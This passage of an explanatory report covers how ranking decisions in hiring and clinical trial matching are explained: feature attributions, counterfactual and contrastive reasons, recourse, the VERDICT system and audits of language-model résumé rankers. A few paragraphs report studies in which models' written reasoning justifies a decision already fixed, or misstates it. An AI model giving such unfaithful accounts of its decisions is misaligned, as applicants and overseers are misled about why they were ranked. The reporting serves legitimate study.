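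Heuss and colleagues instead tested how closely quicker methods came to the "true" attributions, which they estimated with 65,536 samples. On a search benchmark with 136 features, RankingSHAP misplaced the three most important features by an average of 0.7 positions, compared with 13.2 for the better version of Rank-LIME and 24.1 for ordinary SHAP. But they defined the true attributions as the quantity that RankingSHAP approximates. The result shows that RankingSHAP approximates that quantity well, but it doesn't show whether readers should want attributions defined that way.

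The hiring example in the RankingSHAP paper is closer to what an auditor needs. Its ranker multiplies the scores of graduates from one university by 0.7. When a strong candidate from that university joined the list, RankingSHAP gave the university a higher attribution than on an ordinary list, while the two comparison methods did not. But RankingSHAP's attribution for the university also rose when the list mixed American, Dutch and German graduates, because the ranker then had to use the university to interpret their grades. A high attribution can help an auditor decide where to look, but the auditor still has to find out whether the ranker's use of the feature is fair.

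The RankSHAP paper also reports a study in which 30 people saw five passages and a bar chart of word attributions, then tried to guess the ranker's order. Their guesses had an average tau of 0.56 with RankSHAP's charts, 0.52 with RankingSHAP's and 0.23 with random ones. The small gap between the first two is weak evidence that people would notice a difference.

The methods' designers ran all of these evaluations. *Local Point-wise Explanations of LambdaMART* independently compared EXS and another ranking-specific method with plain LIME and SHAP, on rankers made of many small decision trees. No method was consistently faithful, and the ranking-specific ones were not consistently better than the general ones. The paper tested only explanations of single items, so it doesn't show whether RankingSHAP or RankSHAP is better.

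Tests outside ranking give some evidence that attributions identify features a model relies on. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) removed features from models that predict how goods travel. Removing the five most important features according to SHAP changed the predicted probabilities by 19.3 percentage points, compared with 17.9 points for LIME's top five and 5.9 points for five random features.

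### When methods disagree

Two explanation methods can both beat random guessing and still give different reasons. The Rank-LIME paper reviews earlier research in which LIME and DeepSHAP, a faster version of SHAP for neural networks, gave very different explanations of the same search rankings. DeepSHAP's explanations also correlated only weakly with one another when researchers changed the reference document that represented "no information".

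Faithfulness tests often can't settle disagreements between attribution methods. *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning* (2026) found two methods that ranked features in noticeably different orders but had nearly the same fidelity. An employer could therefore choose the method that gives more comfortable reasons and cite a test result about as good as the other's.

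Deletion tests like the freight study's also check only part of what makes a reason faithful. They remove features in order of importance, so methods that rank the features the same way get the same score. In *Stability Bands for Feature Attribution* (2026), three methods ranked the features of a phone-price model identically and all scored 0.980, although they divided the credit differently. The score doesn't show whether the top feature mattered slightly more than the second or several times as much, and a recruiter should word a reason differently in each case.

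The result can also depend on what replaces a deleted feature. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) compared replacement procedures for models that detect attacks on computer networks. When the procedure changed, LIME's average faithfulness for neural networks fell from 0.28 to −0.07, and two other methods swapped places. SHAP stayed first, scoring 0.63 and then 0.62.

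Even two runs of the same method can give different results, because each may sample different sets of features. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) found that SHAP's feature order was the most stable across repeated runs on the datasets it tested. SHAP's reasons are therefore easier to reproduce, but they can still be wrong.

### Correlated features and impossible candidates

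Related features make credit hard to divide. Suppose the employer's software stores skills in two identical columns, "skills" and "keyword match", each with a weight of 0.25. Every candidate keeps the same score and place, but the whole-list calculation now gives each column 0.68, or 1.36 together, where skills alone had 1.19. Experience loses almost two-thirds of its credit, dropping from 0.19 to 0.07, and availability moves from −0.39 to −0.43.

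Real features are rarely exact copies of each other, but many overlap, as age and years of experience do. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) compared the ranking of features by attribution with their ranking by measured effect. On house-price data, the correlation was 0.63 for SHAP and 0.71 for LIME. On data with 11 correlated chemical measurements, it was 0.29 for SHAP and 0.31 for LIME. These lower correlations are still better than chance, but too low to say confidently which of two related features mattered more.

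Hiding one feature while keeping a related one can also create candidates who couldn't exist. In Heuss and colleagues' hiring example, the best Dutch grade is 10 and the best American grade is 4. If the method replaces a Dutch graduate's university with an American one and leaves the grade at 8, the ranker receives a grade twice the American maximum. An opaque model may give such a candidate an odd score, which will affect the attribution.

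Rank-LIME tries to avoid the problem by measuring how features vary together in the training data and altering them in the same pattern, which makes the altered cases more realistic. But if two features always move together, a linear model fitted to those cases can't show which one the ranker used.

Attributions also depend on the baseline, the values substituted for hidden features, just as the reason for B's score depended on the comparison. Changing the baseline can reverse a reason. C's skills raise C's score by 0.04 relative to the pool average but lower it by 0.05 relative to A. For a weighted sum, the baseline doesn't affect RankingSHAP, because using the same substitute for everyone adds the same amount to every score. The baseline does matter when features interact, as university and grades do.

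### Text without ready-made features

CVs and personal statements don't come divided into features. EXS, Rank-LIME and RankSHAP treat each word as a feature, and RankSHAP deletes every occurrence of a word at once. Treating words as separate features ignores their order, and deleting "not" from "not available until June" changes the meaning of the text the ranker scores.

Deleting one word at a time is particularly unreliable, because a CV that mentions both "SQL" and "databases" may score the same if either word is deleted. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) compared methods on six models that make decisions from free text, in tasks including medical triage. SHAP and LIME, which remove words in groups, found the influential words more reliably than one-at-a-time deletion.

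A list of word attributions may still be too simple to describe a ranker accurately. In the Rank-LIME tests, linear explanations were about 30% more faithful for BM25, a formula that counts keywords, than for a BERT ranker. Lyu and Anand argue in *Listwise Explanations for Ranking Models Using Multiple Explainers* that one simple ranker may not be enough to imitate a complex one, so they combine several.

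Recruiters also think about criteria such as experience, which a CV may express through dates, job titles and project descriptions. To report how much experience affected the ranking, someone has to decide which words count as experience. Moving "managed" from experience to skills would change the credit given to both criteria, even though the CV and the ranking stayed the same.

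## Reasons that say what would change the outcome

C's attributions show that experience held C back more than anything else. They don't show how much more experience C would have needed, or whether an earlier start date would have worked instead. A counterfactual reason describes a change that would have led to a different result, while a contrastive reason explains why one option ranked above another.

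### Why A and not C

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of findings from the social sciences, reports that people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened rather than something else. They then look for the differences between the two cases.

On a shortlist, the score differences that explain a rejection depend on which candidate is used for comparison. Candidate A scored 0.04 higher than C, gaining 0.05 from skills and 0.03 from experience but losing 0.04 on availability. B beat C on experience alone. If a recruiter tells C only that A had stronger skills, C won't learn that someone with weaker skills also got an interview. Comparing C with B is more informative, because B took the last interview place.

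Castelnovo, Crupi and colleagues (2024) turn this kind of comparison into a general method in *Evaluative Item-Contrastive Explanations in Rankings*. For a weighted sum, they split the gap between two items' scores into one term per criterion, as in the calculation that put A ahead of B. The explanation lists the main terms in each item's favor. They include the lower-ranked item's advantages because readers already tend to favor whatever is at the top.

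They tried the method on the records of 215 students at an Indian college, using a model that predicts which students find jobs. In their scenario, a recruiter can interview five people and wants to compare the fifth candidate with the sixth. The generated text lists the fifth candidate's better school marks, then the sixth's work experience and better degree mark. It also includes a reminder that the recruiter can change the order.

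The text deliberately contains no numbers, which makes it easy to read but hides that one difference is much larger than the other. The fifth candidate's final school mark was 25 points higher, while the sixth's degree mark was only 2.5 points higher. The text also opens by stating that both candidates are qualified, although the model predicts only whether they will find a job. Castelnovo and colleagues did not test the explanations on recruiters.

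### What would have put C on the shortlist

To make the shortlist, C or D has to beat B's score of 0.72. If only one criterion changes, C gets in with experience above 0.60, skills above 0.86 or availability above 0.85. D gets in with skills above 0.64, but even perfect experience would leave D at 0.71.

Which of C's changes is smallest depends on how we measure them. Skills needs the smallest numerical increase, but C might offer an earlier start date tomorrow and need a year to learn a new skill. A program that minimizes straight-line distance would change all three criteria, adding about 0.04 to skills and 0.02 to each of the others. *Counterfactual Explainable Recommendation* (2021) adds a penalty for every feature changed, which discourages spreading the change this way. It explains why an item is on a list by finding the smallest change that would drop it below the first item left out.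 B, for example, would lose the interview to C if B's experience fell below 0.80.

A reason can describe a change to the employer's criteria instead of to the candidate. *CREDENCE* (2023), a tool for explaining search results, can also look for changes to the query that would raise a document's rank. In hiring, the closest equivalent is a change to the job requirements. If the employer moved slightly more than 0.06 of weight from experience to skills, C would replace B. C can't act on this, but a hiring manager who is unsure about the weights would want to know it.

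With an opaque ranker, a program has to search for a change that would alter the outcome, and the result can be too long to use as a reason. In *Why This, Not That?*, Varasteh, Bogina and colleagues (2026) looked for the items in a user's history that put one recommendation above another. In one example, *Alien* ranked above *Braveheart* because the user had liked *Halloween*, *Forbidden Planet* and *Brazil*. Across three datasets and two recommenders, their best method reversed the chosen pair for 77% to 92% of users, but it had to remove an average of 7 to 24 items. SHAP reversed the pair for only 32% to 63% of users, although the researchers had grouped each user's items into ten clusters to make SHAP practical, which may have hurt its results. They have not yet tested whether users find the explanations helpful.

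A counterfactual for one person may require changes to other people. *Explaining Expert Search and Team Formation Systems with ExES* (2024) found that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio would enter the top ten for a search if nine skills were added, some of them to people in his network.

An explanation can also be wrong because it names a change that would lower an item's score but not its rank. In *Plausible Counterfactual Explanations of Recommendations*, Černý, Němeček and colleagues (2025) searched for the smallest change to a user's history that would remove an item from the top five or ten. When they required only that the item's score fall below the original cutoff, about 30% of the items stayed on the list, because changing the history can lower competing scores too. They solved this by requiring enough other items to score at least as high as the target item to fill the list.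 The same problem could arise with a listwise language model, where editing one CV may change how the model ranks the others in the same window.

### Advice that expires

C would also get an interview, without changing anything, if B withdrew. But C could also follow the employer's advice and still not get one. Suppose the employer tells C to raise experience above 0.60 and D to raise skills above 0.64. C raises experience to 0.61, which gives a score of 0.723, and D raises skills to 0.65, which gives a score of 0.725. Both now beat B, but the shortlist is A and D, and C is still third. Each piece of advice was correct when the employer gave it, but C's didn't work because D also improved.

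In *Setting the Right Expectations* (2023), Fonseca, Bell and colleagues include this competition in their definition of recourse, the research term for what a rejected person can do to get a better outcome. With k places, the score to beat is the kth highest, so it changes with the pool. They simulated rounds of applications in which successful applicants left, rejected ones received advice and tried again, and new applicants arrived. They measured how often people who followed the advice succeeded. Across nine versions of the simulation, each lasting 50 rounds, the advice was rarely reliable.

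Advisers can set a target above the old cutoff to allow for the competition. *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition* (Jabbari, 2026) compared targets on four real income and credit datasets and two synthetic ones. Advice that aimed at the old cutoff took effort to follow but barely raised people's chances. This is partly because the setup kept those accepted in the first round in the competition, and they already scored at or above that cutoff. In a new hiring round, the people already hired would normally be gone.

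Higher targets got more people accepted but required them to change more. On Californian income data, Jabbari's method got 51.4% of initially rejected people accepted when they could make large changes, compared with 9.6% when they could make only small ones. Giving everyone the same higher target worked about as well as the method's personalized targets and required little more than half as much change.

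These success rates count only people who were rejected at first. The number of places is fixed, so each one who gets in pushes someone else out. *Your Recourse, My Loss?* (2025) argues that designers should consider these effects on others instead of treating each person's advice as a separate problem. Jabbari's method also chooses whom to advise. On one income dataset, it advised 84% of the rejected men who could reach the original cutoff but only 67% of the women, and the men's chances improved about twice as much.

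*Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (2025) proposes training the adviser to predict how its own recommendations will change the applicant pool. An employer without such a system can still give a reason that stays true whoever applies later, such as "Experience above 0.60 would have put you on this shortlist." Saying "Raise your experience above 0.60 and we will interview you" would be a prediction about people who may not have applied yet.

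### How VERDICT decides whether a patient is eligible

Competition affects clinical trial eligibility much less. A trial that requires stage IV cancer does so regardless of who else applies. The trial-matching system VERDICT uses this to produce counterfactual reasons that a program can check.

VERDICT uses language models to read the documents and write the explanation, but not to make the decision. A language model first breaks the trial's criteria into small conditions, such as a diagnosis or a lab value, and records how "and", "or" and "not" connect them. It then looks for each condition in the patient's record. A condition is observed if the record shows whether the patient meets it. If the record doesn't show this but a written policy supplies a default, the condition is imputed. For instance, a policy may assume that patients have not had a heart attack unless the record mentions one.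 All other conditions are unresolved.

VERDICT then decides eligibility with a solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical and numerical statements can all be true together. The patient is eligible if all the criteria can be true given the observed and imputed values. The solver may give unresolved conditions whatever values help the patient qualify, and VERDICT reports those values as assumptions.

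If the patient is ineligible, a second optimization keeps the trial's criteria fixed and discards as few of the patient's values as possible so that the criteria can be met. The discarded values are the pivotal conditions, the fewest that would have to change to reverse the decision. If the patient is eligible, the optimization finds the fewest changes that would make the patient ineligible. A language model then puts the result into words but, like JobMatchAI's narrator, cannot change the decision.

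Consider an invented trial with five requirements and a patient whose record covers three of them:

| Requirement | Patient's record | Status | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age 18 or over | 58 | Observed | Yes |
| Stage IV cancer | Stage IV | Observed | Yes |
| Kidney filtration rate of at least 60 | 52 | Observed | No |
| No heart attack in the past six months | Not mentioned; policy assumes none | Imputed | Yes |
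| No hepatitis B | Not mentioned; no policy | Unresolved | Open |

The patient is ineligible, and the stated reason is that their filtration rate is 52 and the trial requires at least 60. Discarding that one value is enough to remove the conflict with the trial's requirements. If a new test gives 63, the solver finds the patient eligible, assuming they do not have hepatitis B. Staff need to confirm that they don't.

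The reason depends on the hospital's policy. If the hospital treated untested patients as infected, the first decision would have two pivotal conditions, and the new kidney result alone would not reverse it.

The optimization gives every value the same weight, so the fewest changes are not always the easiest to make. If a trial would accept either a younger patient or one with two better test results, VERDICT would select the change in age, because that is one change instead of two.

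### Accuracy against language-model matchers

*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* compares VERDICT with systems in which a language model makes the decision itself. The comparison uses F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if a system finds most of the eligible pairs and is usually right when it calls a pair eligible.

| Patient-trial pairs | Underlying model | VERDICT | Best language-model matcher |
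|---|---|---|---|
| 552 | GPT-4.1 | 0.900 | 0.884 |
| 552 | GPT-4o | 0.836 | 0.806 |
| 552 | GPT-4o mini | 0.754 | 0.691 |
| 363 | GPT-5 mini | 0.828 | 0.776 |
| 363 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.800 | 0.704 |
| 363 | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.738 | 0.663 |

VERDICT came first every time, so moving the decision to a solver did not reduce accuracy. A solver alone doesn't explain the lead, because another solver-based system scored only 0.47 to 0.70 on the 363 pairs. On the 552 pairs, VERDICT's lead was smallest with GPT-4.1, where the uncertainty intervals overlap. The models tested are all well behind the best of late 2026, and a stronger model might eliminate VERDICT's lead.

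The reference answers are also uncertain. Five GPT-5 judges decided them by majority vote for the 552 pairs. A clinician checked 32 pairs, a sample weighted toward pairs on which the systems disagreed, and at first disagreed with the judges on 15. After reading the judges' reasoning, the clinician called ten of the 15 ambiguous, came to agree with the judges on four and still disagreed on one. Most of the ambiguity was over whether a doctor could wait until the screening visit to check a missing fact.

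The 363 pairs have official human judgments, but the assessors made them for a search task. VERDICT's designers had a formal version of the trial for only these 363 of the 1,000 sampled pairs, so trials that are hard to formalize may be underrepresented. All patient records in both sets are synthetic.

### Following a policy on missing information

Much of the disagreement between systems comes from how they handle information missing from a record. In one of the paper's examples, a 65-year-old man has signs of a blood clot in the lung after a hip replacement. VERDICT classified him as eligible for a trial and listed 12 items to check at the visit, although his record confirmed only one inclusion criterion, that he was at least 18. A language-model matcher classified him as ineligible because the record contained no scan confirming the clot. VERDICT's decision matched the reference answer,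 but it meant little more than that nothing in the record ruled him out.

A hospital might reasonably want either approach, as long as the system applies it to every patient. VERDICT's designers tested whether two language-model matchers could follow a written policy on missing information. They ran each matcher on GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini and gave it more help at each stage:

| What the matcher received | Decisions that followed the policy |
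|---|---|
| Patient record and trial criteria | 63–70% |
| The written policy as well | 65–68% |
| Verified conditions and values as well | 69–72% |
| Missing values already filled in under the policy | 71–81% |

Adding the policy to the prompt made little difference. Even when the matchers had a value for every condition the policy covered and only had to combine those values, at least 19% of their decisions did not follow the policy. An applicant could therefore be rejected over a gap in their record that the same system did not count against someone else.

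By design, VERDICT follows the policy whenever its inputs are correct, because its solver computes the decision that the policy and the formal criteria require.

The VERDICT paper warns that a strict policy would disadvantage patients with sparse records, and that the completeness of records varies with language, insurance and continuity of care. The designers could not measure this effect on synthetic patients. Wrongful rejections are also hard to notice, because nobody reviews patients the software doesn't suggest.

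### Which explanations a clinician preferred

A clinician compared VERDICT's explanations with those of two language-model matchers, using 16 patient-trial pairs for each matcher and not knowing which system wrote each explanation. Against ZSPM, a published system that judges the criteria one by one, VERDICT won 13 comparisons and tied three. Against LLMMatch, a prompt the designers had tuned themselves, it won 11, tied two and lost three. The clinician rated VERDICT's explanations 5.00 out of 5 for helping the reader act, and ZSPM's 3.12.

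The reviewing clinicians were coauthors who knew the aims of the research, and they may have recognized VERDICT's layout by its list of items to confirm. The samples are also very small once divided by whether each system was right. In the four comparisons where ZSPM matched the reference answer and VERDICT did not, the clinician still preferred VERDICT's explanation three times and called the fourth a tie. This suggests that a well-organized explanation can persuade a reader even when the decision is wrong, although four cases prove little and the reference answers may be wrong. The comparison measures how plausible and useful the explanations are, while their faithfulness to the formal decision comes from the solver.

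### Correct reasoning from a misread document

VERDICT's guarantee covers the formal conditions and values, but not whether the language model extracted them correctly from the documents. If a trial accepts people aged 18 to 65 and the model records only "at least 18", the solver will correctly determine that a 70-year-old meets the recorded requirement. The stated reason will be faithful to the decision even though the patient is ineligible for the trial.

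VERDICT's designers used a separate language model to audit 40 trials and found this kind of mistake, an incomplete range, in at least four. They counted incomplete ranges separately from the main result, in which 328 of 348 criteria were fully correct. The other 20 criteria, an average of one for every two trials, had faults such as a mishandled "not" or a missing condition. Many such faults make no difference to a particular patient but can still produce a wrong decision or a wrong pivotal condition for another.

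The designers also traced all 59 cases in which VERDICT, running on GPT-5 mini, disagreed with the official answers for the 363 pairs:

| Source of disagreement | Cases |
|---|---|
| Missing information handled differently from the reference | 31 |
| Reference judged relevance more broadly than strict eligibility | 14 |
| Criteria misread | 10 |
| Criteria that a patient record cannot settle | 3 |
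| Trial text incomplete | 1 |

Misreading changed only 10 of the 363 decisions, less than 3%. The largest group may not be errors, because the reference answers came with no stated policy on missing information. But real hospital records are longer than these synthetic ones and often contain contradictions, so misreadings would probably be more common with them. Misreadings are one reason VERDICT's decisions do not always reverse when researchers edit the written record to remove the stated obstacle and rerun the whole system.

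VERDICT links each formal condition to the sentence it came from, so a reader can catch a misreading by comparing the two. The designers worry that readers will skip this check because the solver's output looks like a proof.

### Putting eligible options in order

A patient may be eligible for a dozen trials, and VERDICT's yes-or-no decisions don't show which one to try first. Ranking them requires deciding how much weight to give expected benefit, travel and the burden of extra tests. The eligibility criteria don't specify these weights, so the patient and the doctor would have to set them.

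Ranking trials by simple counts from VERDICT's output has drawbacks. Putting trials with the fewest unresolved conditions first would favor trials with short lists of criteria. Ranking near misses by their number of pivotal conditions would treat a repeat blood test the same as a change in the stage of a cancer.

If a trial has fewer places than eligible patients, the patients also have to be ranked, as they are for donor lungs. A patient who met the pivotal condition by raising their filtration rate to 63 would then be eligible but could still lose a place to someone ranked higher, and would need a contrastive reason to understand why.

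## How language models rank candidates

VERDICT uses a language model to extract facts from documents and a solver to make the decision. A language model can also judge the candidates itself. The ranking then depends on the candidates, the form of judgment the employer asks for and sometimes which candidate comes first in the prompt.

### From text to an order

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a number for every token in its vocabulary and converts these numbers into probabilities. A ranker can use either the written answer or the token probabilities.

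Yes-or-no judgments show the difference. Jedidi, Chuang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't "Overthink" Passage Reranking*, describe a common way of ordering search results. The software asks a model whether a passage is relevant to a query and reads off z₁ and z₀, the model's numbers for "true" and "false". The passage's score is

R = e^z₁ / (e^z₁ + e^z₀)

A passage with z₁ = 2 and z₀ = 0 has an R of 0.88, and a passage with z₁ = 1 and z₀ = 0 has an R of 0.73. The model would most likely write "true" for both, but the first ranks higher. An employer who sees only the written answers can sort applicants into two groups but can't rank them within each group.

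If a language model writes a score for each candidate, such as 72 out of 100, sorting the scores ranks the candidates. With a rubric, the model answers a question about each requirement, such as whether the résumé shows any use of SQL, and the employer's own rule combines the answers. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares asking about one requirement per call with asking about the whole rubric at once. It treats separate calls as the main method because of the halo effect, in which a strong impression on one requirement influences a rater's judgment of the others.

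A language model's scores can contradict its direct comparisons. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), models scored each answer in a pair separately and then chose between the two. They often chose the answer they had scored lower.

### Before the verdict, after it or in a second call

A language model generates each token using only the text before it, so a justification written after a score cannot have affected that score. Hoffmann and colleagues prompted Gemini to give the score on the first line and a justification of up to two sentences on the second. They write that asking for an explanation has been shown to improve performance on complex evaluations, but here the explanation could improve the score only if it came first.

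A justification written after the score can still be faithful, because the model uses the same profile for both, and whatever raised the score may also shape the explanation. But the explanation only has to fit the score, and models are good at writing text that does. *Teach-to-Reason with Scoring* (2025) tested rationales written before and after the score in a system that grades essays. Those written after were rated higher for coherence and for how correctly they justified the score. These ratings measure plausibility, so an employer who picked a prompt for its convincing explanations might well pick one that puts the score first, where the explanation could not have influenced the decision.

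If a model writes its reason first, the reason becomes part of the input for the verdict and can influence it. But the answer may already be determined before the model writes the reason. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) calls this a pre-committed answer. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied models deciding whether to use a software tool. A simple classifier could often predict the decision from a model's internal activity before the model had written any reasoning. When the researchers altered that activity to push the model toward the opposite decision, the decision flipped in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the test. The reasoning then often justified the new decision.

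This does not happen in every model. *Why2Speak* (2026) ran a similar test on a model that chooses whether to act or abstain. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a classifier reading the model's internal activity scored 0.64 to 0.68 through the first three-quarters of the reasoning, no better than one given only the text, and 0.976 at the end. Neither experiment involved ranking people, so an employer who puts the reason first would still have to test whether that makes a difference.

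An employer can also request the explanation in a separate call after the ranking is finished, so that the text cannot change the order, as with JobMatchAI's narrator. But the second call has no access to the computation that produced the result. It can report the ranker's factor scores if it receives them, but if it receives only a résumé and a score of 72, its explanation of the score is a guess.

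Many current models also write a chain of thought before their visible answer, so the order of the score and the reasons in that answer does not show which the model wrote first.

### One set of résumés, six forms of judgment

In a November 2026 audit, Roy and colleagues measured how much the form of judgment matters. They took 14 Indian job descriptions, in fields from software to surgery, and for each one generated a résumé that met every requirement. They then created variants by removing one to three required qualifications or adding up to three preferred ones. For example, they might remove SQL experience from a software engineer's résumé or add Docker, a tool for packaging software. Each job had 15 versions, making 210 résumés in total.

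Experts in these fields compared versions that differed by one qualification and agreed with the intended order about 80% of the time, so the "correct" answer was open to some dispute for the smallest changes.

Four models with downloadable weights judged every résumé 20 times using each single-résumé method. This table gives the percentage of jobs in which a model's average judgment fell after the résumé lost one required qualification:

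| Model | Shortlist or reject | 1 to 5 | 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 7% | 64% | 86% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 50% | 93% | 79% |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 0% | 43% | 79% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 71% | 79% | 100% |

Scores out of 100 reflected the change most often for three of the four models. This measure favors fine scales because the average of 20 scores out of 100 rarely stays exactly the same, so random variation alone would lower it in about half the jobs. But after three removals, the scores fell in 93% to 100% of jobs, which is too often to be explained by chance, while the shortlisting rate fell in 14% to 86%.

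For one software engineering job, MiniMax-M3 gave the complete résumé an average score of 72.0. The average fell to 59.5 when three of the required qualifications were removed and rose to 81.2 when three preferred ones were added. But when asked for a yes-or-no decision, the model shortlisted every version every time.

All four models reliably detected added qualifications, but they were less reliable at detecting removed requirements, which a rubric should make easy to see. Detection rates for removals ranged from 26% for MiniMax-M3 to 87% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. MiniMax-M3's score fell after the same removals in 13 of the 14 jobs, even though its rubric mostly didn't show what was missing. If an employer displayed that rubric to explain the score, an applicant without SQL might see a tick beside SQL and a low score that partly reflects the lack of it.

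A score also means different things on different models. Roy and colleagues found that the cutoff that best reproduced each model's own yes-or-no decisions was 53 for MiniMax-M3, 56 for Nemotron-3-Ultra and 73 for the other two. An applicant who scored 65 would pass on the first two models and fail on the others. An employer who replaced the model but kept the old cutoff could therefore unintentionally change the length of the shortlist.

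The models also gave the requirements unequal weights that no employer had chosen. For a mid-level software engineer, GPT-OSS-120B took off about 20 points for missing SQL but only about 4 for missing automated testing. DeepSeek-V4-Pro added about 2 points when automated testing was missing. The audit also found that a model's justification sometimes did not match its decision, so an employer has to check the two separately.

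### Which candidate the model sees first

Comparing candidates directly avoids the need for a threshold, but the order in which they are presented affects the result. When Roy and colleagues showed models two résumés, all four models chose the stronger one more often when it came second. Nemotron-3-Ultra chose it 58% more often, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 45% more often. These two models chose it less than half the time when it came first, although some of the remaining answers may have been ties. In lists of four, the strongest résumé was most likely to be chosen when it came last.

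Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found the opposite after sending 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five other models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. In lists of four, being listed first improved a candidate's rank by an average of 0.11 places. These models had to rank every candidate but could declare ties, while the models in the other audit had to pick one person to progress. Either the different task or the choice of models could explain the conflicting results. An employer therefore cannot assume that first or last is the better position and adjust for it.

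Labels can have a similar effect. *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* (2026) tested a model trained to pick the right résumé from a list. The model did best when that résumé came first, but shuffling the labels showed that much of the advantage came from the label "A". An employer who shuffles the applicants and still calls the first one "A" will leave this bias in place.

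The usual remedy is to repeat the judgment with the candidates in different orders and average the results. A pair needs two runs. Ten candidates have about 3.6 million possible orders, but ten runs are enough to put each candidate in every position once if the list is rotated by one place each time. Each run may produce its own explanation, and these can conflict when the winner changes. If the employer shows the explanation from one run, the recruiter reads reasons for that run's ranking, which may differ from the averaged ranking on the screen.

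### Recovering the weights behind the scores

Even a model that scores each candidate separately gives their attributes weights that nobody wrote down. Hoffmann and colleagues at the freelance marketplace Malt estimated these weights with a full factorial design, which includes every combination of the attributes studied.

An invented example shows why a factorial design was needed. Suppose a model starts everyone at 4 points, adds 2 for long experience and adds 1 for good reviews. On a real marketplace, experienced freelancers tend to have more reviews. If all of them have good reviews and nobody else does, they score 7 and everyone else scores 4, so experience appears to add 3 points. A factorial design adds the missing combinations, so the four profiles score 4, 5, 6 and 7. The experienced freelancers now average 6.5 and the others 4.5, which gives the correct difference of 2.

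The same reasoning works with more attributes. Each value of one attribute appears equally often with every combination of the others, so no other attribute can explain a difference in average scores. Because the researchers also set the values themselves, the difference is the average causal effect of changing that attribute on the model's score.

Gemini scored each of the 172,800 pairs of profile and project three times, and the team fitted a weighted sum to the averages:

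score = α + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + ε

Here α is the score of a reference profile that matches the project, and each x is 1 if a profile differs from the reference in a particular way and 0 if it does not. The corresponding β is the change in score, and ε is whatever the sum fails to explain. These were some of the changes, on the model's ten-point scale:

| Difference from the reference profile | Change in score |
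|---|---|
| One year of experience when the project asks for five | −2.25 |
| No past projects, ratings or badge on the platform | −1.2 |
| Angular instead of the required Node.js | −0.7 |
| Prefers remote work when the project is on site | −0.5 |
| NestJS, a close substitute for Node.js | −0.3 |
| Daily rate above or below the target | −0.3 to −0.6 |
| Bachelor's degree instead of a master's | −0.06 |
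| Woman's name or Arabic man's name | About 0 |

The order of this table depends partly on which differences the researchers tested. Experience has the largest effect when the alternative is a single year. Every profile had at least some relevant skills, and a freelancer with none would probably have lost much more than 0.7.

In one justification, the model treated part-time availability as negotiable, which is consistent with the small and statistically insignificant effect of preferring part-time work (−0.09). In another, it wrote that a low daily rate might indicate limited experience. The regression shows that low rates reduced the score, but it does not show that inferred inexperience was the reason. The inference is also odd because the profile already stated the freelancer's years of experience.

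Even with an R² of 0.90, the formula does not predict individual scores exactly. The scores had a standard deviation of 1.3, so the unexplained tenth of the variance leaves a typical error of about 0.4 points, more than the penalty for a close substitute skill. The weights describe what Gemini 2.0 Flash generally rewarded in these profiles, but they cannot explain why one freelancer scored 0.2 points higher than another.

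### What an average weight hides

An average effect can be close to zero because opposite effects cancel out. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a second regression that allowed each penalty to differ between groups. A man with an Arabic name and an ideal profile scored 0.026 points lower than a man with a European name and the same profile. If both lacked experience, the man with the Arabic name scored 0.045 higher, because the model penalized his inexperience less. If neither had a reputation on the platform, the man with the Arabic name scored 0.094 lower. Women lost more points than men for charging too little and fewer for charging too much.

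The paper concludes that minority candidates face harsher penalties when their profiles are weaker, but some of these coefficients show the opposite. The differences are all below a tenth of a point, so they would change the order only of candidates with close scores. An auditor who looked only at the average effect of a name would miss them.

Average scores for one occupation may not apply to another. When the team repeated the test with writers of search-engine content, women scored lower on average, and men with Arabic names scored slightly higher.

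The weight a model gives each factor can also change when it ranks profiles together instead of scoring them separately. When Gemini ranked three profiles together in a preliminary test, skills became by far the most important factor, experience and reputation counted for less, and names and education counted for more. The prompt printed for this test is identical to the scoring prompt, so readers cannot check how the researchers presented the three profiles.

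Vohra and Ravikiran found no clear sign that ranking makes names matter more. Across ratings, yes-or-no decisions and rankings, none of their 36 planned comparisons between ethnic groups was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Their ranking results for hiring were precise enough to rule out a penalty as large as one reported in an earlier study of charitable aid, but their results for lending and triage were not.

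### Whether written reasoning improves the order

Gemini's justification came too late to affect its score. Search researchers have tested whether reasoning written earlier would help. Jedidi and colleagues trained two rankers on the same 386,000 examples. One learned to answer "true" or "false" immediately, and the other learned to write a chain of thought first. They also tested the second ranker with its reasoning switched off, by filling in a sentence saying that it had finished thinking. These are the results for the largest models, with NDCG on a scale of 0 to 100:

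| Ranker | Ordinary web searches | Searches that require reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to answer directly | 62.4 | 31.0 |
| Trained to reason first | 57.4 | 27.8 |
| Trained to reason first, reasoning off | 58.8 | 30.8 |

The ranker trained to reason did better with its reasoning turned off, even on the harder searches. Results for smaller models were mixed, and the smallest one's score on the harder searches fell from 15.6 to 11.6 with reasoning turned off.

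This is probably because written reasoning ends in a firm conclusion. After the model has written that a passage is relevant, it gives "true" a probability close to 1, so a very relevant passage gets almost the same score as a slightly relevant one. In one test, the ranker that answered directly scored 11% of passages between 0.1 and 0.9. The ranker that reasoned scored almost none in that range and 29% above 0.9. It was better at separating relevant from irrelevant passages than it was with reasoning off, but worse at ordering the relevant ones. A shortlist depends on that ordering whenever there are more suitable applicants than interviews.

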